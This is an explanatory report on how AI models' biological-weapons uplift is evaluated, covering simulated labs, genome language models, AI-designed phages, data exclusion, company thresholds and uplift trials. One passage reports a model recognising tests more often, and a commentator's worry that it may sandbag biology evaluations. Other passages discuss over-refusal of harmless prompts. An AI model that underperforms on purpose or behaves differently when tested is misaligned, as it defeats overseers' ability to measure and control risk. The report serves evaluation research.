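Physical tests are slow, and some would be unsafe, so evaluators also use simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI says the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of its own results.

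The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no guidance from the testers once a run had started. The test covers much more of a project than ABC-Bench's robot task, which ends when the agent submits one program. It also checks whether the model can recover from mistakes, which the novices in the bench trial struggled to do.

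OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has not yet decided what score would cause concern. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility with several kinds of support available to the model. A high score would therefore suggest what the model could do in an excellent laboratory, but it would be much weaker evidence of what it could do for someone with a few second-hand instruments in a rented room.

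A simulation also leaves out any problem its designers didn't build into it. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "reality gap" in biology, caused by problems such as contamination, mixed-up samples, drifting conditions and failures that produce no warning. An agent that responds well to a clear error message may do badly when an instrument gives a plausible but wrong reading. In ABC-Bench the simulated score was too low, but a simulator that leaves out silent failures would make the score too high. Evaluators can't know whether a new simulation scores agents too high or too low until they have run some of the same work in a real laboratory.

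The model may also behave differently if it detects that the laboratory isn't real. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising tests than of GPT-6 Astra doing so. Mowshowitz worries that the model may be deliberately underperforming on the biological tests, but has no evidence that it is. A simulated laboratory could be especially easy to recognise as a test, since its samples and instruments exist only as text or code.

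### From system capability to user uplift

Most of these tests have no control group. They measure what a system can do, with whatever equipment and staff it had, and the usual comparison is with an earlier method or an expert's score. Measuring uplift would require a different comparison in each case:

| Test | What the researchers compared the result with | A comparison that would measure uplift |
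|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench robot task | Experts writing the program without AI | People with the same robot, half of them with an agent |
| GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio | The standard procedure | Scientists improving the procedure over the same number of rounds, half of them with GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | An earlier benchmark from another laboratory | Scientists using the same automated laboratory with and without GPT-5 |
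| AutoDNA | Yields that experts had achieved | Users of the same instruments with and without the agents |
| Simulated laboratory | No threshold yet | People running the simulated project with and without the model |

The desk trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the right-hand column because it compared novices with and without AI on coding tasks from ABC-Bench. But the participants only had to submit code, not set up a robot.

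The same system can also provide very different amounts of uplift to different people. Suppose that an automated laboratory completes a project 90% of the time for anyone who can use it. A specialist working by hand succeeds 85% of the time and a novice 7%. The risk ratio is 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06 for the specialist and 0.90 / 0.07 ≈ 13 for the novice. But if only 2 in 100 novices can get access to the laboratory, the success rate among all novices rises only from 7% to

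0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 7% ≈ 8.7%,

a risk ratio of about 1.2. A published score of 90% would be consistent with all three ratios.

For specialists, the main benefit may be saved time, which a success rate doesn't measure. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, already use robots to run experiments but find them surprisingly slow to set up. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, an agent the laboratory introduced in June 2026 that translates a scientist's goal into instructions for a particular robot. If the agent saved a scientist days of work but the same experiments succeeded as before, a trial that counted only successes would find no uplift.

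How far each result applies to other people depends partly on the equipment. ABC-Bench's robot is cheap by laboratory standards, and the human assistant in the physical runs mostly loaded the robot, took photographs and passed on error messages. A careful beginner might manage much of that, although the assistant also had to know what was in each position and at what concentration. AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 types of instrument, and few people outside a large institution could assemble or maintain a similar system. Copying such a laboratory takes much longer than distributing a new model, which can reach millions of users on the day of its release.

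A cloud laboratory partly removes this limit, because customers can use the equipment without owning it. They then depend on the company that runs the laboratory, which can check who they are, refuse an experiment and keep a record of it. None of the published results measures how well such checks work. Turner recommends testing what users can do with the complete system, including whether its screening recognises prohibited experiments before the machines run them. Such a test would measure the model, equipment and safeguards together, as users encounter them.

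## Models trained on biological sequences

Scientists and their agents also use AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so a model can learn their patterns much as a chatbot learns the patterns in English. Evaluators have to test these models differently from chatbots, because the models don't converse and so can't refuse a request or answer a question.

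### What the models take in and return

CAS, a scientific information service, cites a 2026 review that identified 58 studies introducing genome language models. Most of these models take a sequence and return either a score or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that other programs can use. Models that generate new sequences are newer and less common. Only ten of the 88 publications on design that CAS counted dealt with them.

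A protein model typically learns by predicting amino acids that its developers have hidden. After training, the probabilities it assigns can help predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. Suppose the model gives the natural amino acid at one position a probability of 0.40 and a substitute 0.02. The mutation's score is ln(0.02 / 0.40) ≈ −3.0, which suggests damage. A substitute with a probability of 0.30 would score about −0.3, which suggests little effect. The model relies on which amino acids tend to occur together in proteins that evolution has kept, without any description of what the protein does.

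A generative genome model, such as Evo or Evo 2, generates a DNA sequence by predicting one letter after another. Some models also accept a few labels. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* gives the example of a user who specifies a species and how much protein a gene should produce.

Refusal tests can't measure anything in these models, because the input is a string of letters or a label, with no stated purpose, and the output is more letters or a number. A company that runs such a model on its own servers could screen the inputs and outputs. But developers usually publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them decides whether to keep any screening.

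### Leaving data out and controlling access

Developers have therefore mostly tried to limit what the model learns by leaving data out of its training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open is a protein model, and its developers left out a large set of viral proteins. A model that never saw a group of viruses should be worse at predicting anything about them, whereas a chatbot that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Leaving out the data also worsens predictions for legitimate researchers, such as vaccine developers who study those viruses.

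The other main safeguard is to control who can use the model. A developer can keep the weights private, check users' identities and record what they do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, mention an approach that could give trusted users one version of a model and everyone else a version without the sensitive capability. Some legitimate researchers would then keep the capability they would lose under data exclusion, but only if someone decides whom to trust and while the full version stays private.

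*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers were also concerned about training data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* covers safeguards outside the model, including the screening of synthetic DNA and surveillance for outbreaks.

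### Prediction scores on withheld material

To check whether data exclusion has worked, evaluators give the model sequences from the excluded group and measure how well it predicts them. One common measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct letter. A lower score means better prediction. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 amino acids would score ln 20 ≈ 3.0. One that typically assigned the correct amino acid a probability of 0.30 would score about 1.2, and one that typically assigned it 0.20 would score about 1.6.

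Evaluators can also compare a model's mutation scores with laboratory measurements. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The ranking matters more than the raw scores because a biologist usually wants to know which mutations to try first.

A low score on excluded viruses doesn't prove that the exclusion caused it, because some proteins are hard for any model to predict. Evaluators need a comparison model that differs only in having seen the excluded data, much as an uplift trial needs a control group. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. Evaluators also need scores on unrelated proteins to tell whether the effect is selective. In an invented example, a fall in rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.35 for viral proteins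 and from 0.50 to 0.49 for the rest would be selective, while a fall to 0.35 for both would mean that the developer had made a worse model overall.

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, found that excluding data from training was moderately effective at weakening a model's predictions about viral proteins, but not durable once people can modify the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also reports limits to current exclusion practices as a safeguard.

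These scores share a weakness with written benchmarks. They measure whether a model's predictions match known sequences or past experiments, but a user needs to know whether a new sequence will work. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fluent and feasible sequences. A genome can look natural and still fail because its parts don't work together. The paper adds that the less a design resembles known sequences, the less evaluators can infer from its relatives, which makes laboratory tests more important.

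### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The best-known laboratory test of a genome model's output involved bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes. They used ΦX174, a well-studied phage with 11 genes, as their template and targeted a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026. Phages like these could one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

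The team chose 302 designs from thousands and built 285 of them. Sixteen produced working phages, a success rate of 5.6% (95% confidence interval about 3.5% to 8.9%). Standard software for checking viral genomes had put more than 87% of the 302 designs in its top two quality classes. Even if all 16 working phages came from those classes, roughly 15 out of 16 highly rated designs failed. The software was built to judge whether a viral genome looks complete, and an evaluator who stopped at that check would have badly misjudged what the models could do.

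The laboratory work also showed that some of the successes depended partly on mutations that the model did not write. Nine of the 16 phages, or 3.2% of the designs built, had exactly the genome that the model wrote. The other seven had acquired mutations while the team was making or growing them, and some of those mutations were essential for the phage to work. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, took this as a sign that natural evolution had helped to refine the designs.

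The team had selected designs for one bacterial strain, then tested the 16 working phages on eight strains to see which they could infect. Fifteen of the 16 also stopped the growth of a second strain, which scientists had not previously associated with ΦX174. The natural phage did the same, so the models had probably preserved an existing ability that nobody had noticed. None of the phages affected the other six strains.

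Brian Hie, who led the work, told Stanford University (2026) that a few of the designed phages had higher fitness in laboratory tests than natural ΦX174, their template. A mixture of the designed phages also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives did not.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks this kind of model poses less risk than ordinary language models because scientists have to test its designs one by one and most fail. At the study's success rate, a team would have to build about 18 designs for each working phage. A well-equipped laboratory could manage this, but it would be a serious obstacle for a beginner, so the argument is strongest for the novices whom most uplift trials study. The argument also depends on success rates staying low. García Ojalvo hopes future versions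 of the method will be more efficient, but thinks it is unclear whether they will be dramatically better.

### Were the phages new?

King and colleagues conclude that their models produced genomes "divergent from those observed in nature". The preprint's title went further and called the phages "novel", a word the *Science* title leaves out.

In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, posted on 3 December 2026, the blogger eukaryote (2026), who has an academic background in phages, argued that the novelty was overstated. The post compares the study to giving a language model extra training on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, starting with Coleridge's own opening. A slightly altered *Ancient Mariner* would show that the model knows that poem, but not that it can write poetry. The numbers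 come from the study, in which the models had extra training on about 15,000 genomes from ΦX174's family, and the unprocessed data included 134 variants of ΦX174 itself.

The criticism is right about how close the phages are to nature. The 16 working genomes were between 93.2% and 98.8% similar to their nearest natural relatives, and designs that stayed closer worked more often:

| Protein-changing mutations compared with the nearest natural genome | Designs that worked | Expected if the mutations were random |
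|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2.3% |
| 25 to 50 | 11 of 42 (26%) | 0.1% |
| 50 to 75 | 2 of 14 (14%) | about 0% |

None of the remaining 224 designs, which had more mutations than these, produced a working phage.

The last column shows where the poem analogy falls short. A reader can still follow a poem after 30 random word changes, but a phage is much less likely to survive 30 random mutations. Earlier experiments suggest that about one in five protein-changing mutations kills ΦX174. If each of 30 random mutations independently had an 80% chance of being survivable, the phage would survive all of them only 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.1% of the time. The models therefore did much better than chance at choosing changes that work together. Thirteen of the genomes also contained mutations that the team could not trace to any known natural sequence, and one used a version of a gene from a distantly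 related phage, a swap that had failed in earlier experiments with ΦX174.

But random mutation is an easy method to beat. A 2025 review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, asked for comparisons with simpler design methods, such as averaging the sequences of related phages or using older statistical models of the same family. Those methods would also avoid many lethal mutations, because they copy variation that already exists in nature. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the success came from the large genome models. (Both reviewers declared financial interests in biotechnology companies, one of which uses generative AI.)

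The experiments support the claim that AI can write new, working variants of a well-studied phage, but not that it can invent a new kind of virus. At least one of the phages might count as a new species because some definitions put the boundary at 95% similarity, but that reflects the definitions more than the models' abilities. Despite the limited novelty, eukaryote favors stopping, and the post is subtitled "Not yet, anyway - but still, let's stop while we're ahead."

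The study can't show whether data exclusion works, either. Evo's developers deliberately trained the models on phage genomes, so these experiments didn't test them on excluded material.

### When a language model operates the tool

Using a biological model well takes expertise. A user has to choose a suitable model, give it the right input, recognise bad output and decide which designs are worth building. In the phage project, none of six widely used gene-finding programs could find all 11 genes in ΦX174, so the team wrote its own. A novice would probably not have noticed that genes were missing.

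An agent built on a language model could do some of this work. The user would describe a goal in ordinary language, and the agent would run the biological model, read the scores and try again. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity specialist at Fordham University, predicted in comments to Scientific American that future agents might coach non-experts in the finer points of biological design.

An invented example about a harmless task, making an enzyme more stable, shows why separate tests could miss the effect. Suppose the biological model produces a workable design 60% of the time when someone uses it correctly. A novice uses it correctly 5% of the time, and an agent does so 70% of the time. The language model can also suggest designs without the biological model, but only 2% of them work.

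- The novice with the biological model alone succeeds 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of the time.
- The language model alone succeeds 2% of the time.
- The novice whose agent operates the biological model succeeds 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the time.

Someone who tested only the language model would conclude that it is of little use for design, and someone who had experts test the biological model would conclude that it is powerful but that novices can't operate it. Both would be right about what they tested, but neither would predict the 42%.

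A biological model could be safer in some respects when a language model operates it, because the combined system can refuse requests. The provider can also keep records and restrict accounts, which the developer of a downloaded biological model cannot do. However, refusal depends mainly on what the language model and its filters can recognise, and BioSecBench-Refusal found that they often miss hazards that appear only in data files. A company could truthfully report a high refusal rate for its chatbot, and another developer could report low scores on excluded viruses for its protein model, without anyone having tested the two together.

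A conversation doesn't reliably reveal the user's purpose either. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 threat assessment in which Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic said intent was hard to determine and that protecting such content would require information about users' accounts and institutions. Access control may therefore matter for the language model as well as the biological one.

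Published evaluations cover only parts of this combination. SecureBio's ReproBAIT and RAND's tests of agents on specialist biology software measure what agents can do, not how much more a person would achieve with an agent and biological tools than with the same tools alone. No published trial appears to make this comparison, for novices or experts.

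## How test results enter release decisions

An AI company usually decides within weeks of finishing training a model whether to release it and with which safeguards. A bench trial takes months, so the decision depends mostly on benchmarks, agent tests and expert opinion. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic released new models three times in ten weeks and published a judgement of their biological risk each time.

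### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic compares each model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

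Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out which tests bear on each threshold:

| | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Two long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and a test involving DNA screening | Two tests of predicting or designing biological sequences |
| Tests with people | Red teaming and a team planning exercise | Red teaming and a team planning exercise |
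| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Treated as reached | Not reached |

None of these tests involves physical laboratory work.

### The lower threshold and Claude Opus 5.5

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a precaution, not a finding that the model gives people that much help. Anthropic accepts that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it has applied the same classification to new models that are generally more capable than those it already treats as CB-1.

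Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, so Mythos 5.1's scores give a fair idea of the evidence. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the VCT, where the equivalent mark is the experts' average of 0.221. On the DNA screening test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, too few for even the "low concern" level. Anthropic plans to retire that test because a design that passes might not work biologically.

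From these results and the red teaming, Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the lower threshold. The VCT now contributes little to that conclusion, since a model could score less than half as high as Mythos 5.1 and still beat the experts' average.

Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out serious uplift, so it did not have to measure the uplift first (*System card*, 2025).

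Once a company treats the threshold as reached, the remaining risk depends on whether the safeguards work. For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses real-time filters, checks on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. It judges that, with these measures, the risk is low but not negligible.

A refusal test can check the filters only on the routes that the testers use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded its February verdict. Outside researchers who tested only the public product would not have found the gap.

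### The higher threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 depend more on people's opinions. For Mythos 5.1, the company and an outside evaluator, Frontier Design Group, ran an exercise with five teams. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled in using language models, and was given 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists.

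The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge in this scenario. But five teams are too few to conclude much, since the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten even if specialist knowledge made no difference. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried it that way.

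Taken alone, the exercise suggests that Mythos 5.1 could replace some expertise, but Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from another exercise, which had one scenario about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for those produced with Opus 5.5. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing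 data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The feasibility scores and the model's poor judgement are evidence that it could not replace a top specialist. The time estimates suggest that it could still save a team a lot of work, although they are graders' guesses and nobody carried out the work. Anthropic had described a similar combination in June. It judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

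Whether such a model crosses the threshold depends heavily on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. A model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, so a model that falls short of the new threshold might have crossed the earlier one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the changes to its policy as an "updated threshold".

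*Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, also explains that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A threshold can affect a model's release even if the model has not crossed it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, even though it judged that neither model had reached CB-2.

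### Would these tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but doubts the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company decides that the improvement is not enough to matter. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, producing a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

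He also asks what result would have led Anthropic to a different decision. This is the stronger objection because it applies even if progress stays gradual. The graders' estimate of time saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released seven weeks apart. If the two estimates are comparable, the exercise can detect a change, but outsiders cannot tell how large a change would cross the threshold. A company can set a number in advance and still use judgement when a model comes close to it.

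A step change could also happen after release, too late for pre-release tests to detect. Users might learn to check a model's ideas with another program, or a company might build a tool that corrects the model's usual mistakes. Regular tests of released models would be more likely to catch such a change, especially if they used the tools built since release.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI relies more on fixed scores for its written laboratory tests, such as the expert-based thresholds it applied to GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can therefore see how far a model scores above or below each threshold, but the final classification is still a precautionary judgement.

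OpenAI has no such thresholds yet for some of its newer tests. In one that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorised the answers during training. But 21 results are too few to distinguish a good predictor from a very good one. If a model got 70% of them right, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

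To assess novel threats, OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual restrictions. They used brief, open-ended prompts like those of someone without specialist knowledge, and found that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats. Anthropic's reviewers noticed a similar lack of originality in Mythos 5.1, so the two companies' results partly support each other. But a test with deliberately simple prompts is weak evidence about what a specialist could get from the model with better ones.

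### Trials take longer than releases

In a February 2026 article for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes that careful trials do not fit commercial schedules. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. During the Active Site trial, companies launched four frontier models.

Outside testers often have little time too. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 to test the model's AI research ability. An eight-week trial of biology skills would not fit into that period. If researchers had started one on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 would have come out during the trial and Mythos 5.2 about two weeks after it ended.

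Righetti thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT benchmark and $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. Companies can reuse a benchmark on every new model, which makes each result much cheaper. But Righetti argues that a benchmark becomes much less useful once models outscore the experts, often within months, so the annual costs of trials and benchmarks differ less than the totals do.

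That argument is strongest when a benchmark is used to rule out danger, not to compare models. A trial could also cost more if researchers want a clearer answer. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 500 people in each group, roughly the number needed to detect a modest improvement in the low success rates of 2025, would cost about $12 million. The true figure would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed.

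Righetti considers a lack of skilled staff the main barrier to running these trials. The Active Site team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. A permanent team could reuse much of that work, and adding another AI model is fairly simple once the team has recruited participants. Companies could pay for the trials jointly, or government AI institutes could run them.

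He therefore proposes that companies keep using fast tests for each release, while a separate team runs in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the fast tests still predict what people can do. If benchmark scores have risen sharply since the last trial but novices' success has not, companies could give the benchmarks less weight. If both have risen, the next increase in benchmark scores would be a more serious warning.

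Even with two trials a year, a model released just after one began would not be tested until the next started six months later. That trial would take two months. Active Site published its results about six months after its last sessions, so at that pace results could appear about 14 months after the model's release. Sharing early results with developers would shorten the wait. For periods when evidence is needed constantly, Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants as companies release new models.

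### Why the proposal depends on reversible releases

Righetti's proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds more uplift than the company expected from the benchmarks, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. The model would have been riskier than intended for a few months, which Righetti thinks may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely during that time. The assumption fails if the company can't reverse the release, if the possible harm is too great, or if the next trial is too far away.

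Companies have changed hosted models quickly in 2026. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it after the US government imposed export controls three days later, and restored it once the government lifted them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had caught too many harmless requests. The company could also make the filter stricter in the same way.

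A company can reverse a release once it notices a problem, which stops future use but can't take back what users have already learned. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that reports published with a model describe its safeguards only at launch, so SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly. Between early October and early November, most models from ten developers barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Repeating such tests can detect changes in a safeguard between bench trials.

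Developers need in-depth evidence about an open-weight model before they release it, because they cannot recall it afterward. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the model, modify it, and run it without the developer's filters. A later trial could lead the developer to withhold the next model, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

Trials of hosted models could provide some of that evidence, because open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones. If a trial found little uplift from a leading hosted model, an open-weight model that later reached the same level would be less worrying. But the results must arrive in time. If open-weight models trail by six months, one could match a hosted model before the next half-yearly trial had finished testing that hosted model. Someone could also train the open-weight model further on biological tasks,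 which would make it different from the model in the trial.

Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop and using them early helps reduce needless refusals. A company that started only after a worrying result would have to delay its next release or operate without adequate protection in the meantime.

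### Novices or experts

The Active Site trial studied novices, and some critics think this was the wrong choice. They argue that experts benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time novices succeeded in a trial, models might already have been helping people with partial expertise for a long time, so companies that waited for that result could be late. Past attacks also involved trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

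Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have a doctorate in biology, and the same tiny share of each group would attempt an attack. Novices would make about 1,500 attempts for every attempt by an expert. Even if AI raised the experts' success rate from zero to 100%, raising the novices' rate by only 0.07 percentage points would add as many successes.

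No realistic trial could detect a rise that small, so although the argument from numbers is a reason to worry about novices, a trial of novices could not show that the worry was unfounded. The calculation also assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to try and to get access to a laboratory, which is doubtful. An expert's successful attempt might also do more harm.

Evidence from actual use is limited. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users Anthropic blocked were scientists, which fits the critics' concern about trained users. But Anthropic could report only the cases it detected, and it may detect advanced work over many conversations more easily than a beginner's basic questions.

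Novices are also easier to study because they start from a similar level, so two randomly assigned groups should be well matched. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience both count as experts, so a small trial of experts could end up with unequal groups. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. This design compares each expert with themselves, but it requires two equally difficult tasks, and experts may use what they learned in the first task to do better on the second.

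Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now. He expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and dual-use research needs stricter oversight. As of early December 2026, no randomised bench trial with experts appears to have been published. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists used written tasks, and the experiments in which scientists worked with GPT-5 had no control group.

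The choice of participants should depend on the decision a trial is meant to inform. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training, and most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, so repeating that trial would be directly relevant to CB-1. It would provide very little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic currently assesses CB-2 without any bench trial.

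### What official bodies require

Official rules leave the choice of tests largely to the companies. Anthropic has a compliance framework for two sets of these rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summaries of their assessments, but it does not specify an uplift trial.

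The EU code is more specific about methods. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations for several risks, including chemical and biological ones. The code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, along with benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. A company could follow the code without running a bench trial if its other evaluations met the required standard.

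The UK's AI Security Institute does some of this research itself, including the trial in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols. It also tests models that companies voluntarily share before release. But it is a research body without regulatory powers, so it cannot require a company to run an uplift trial or to wait for the results before releasing a model.
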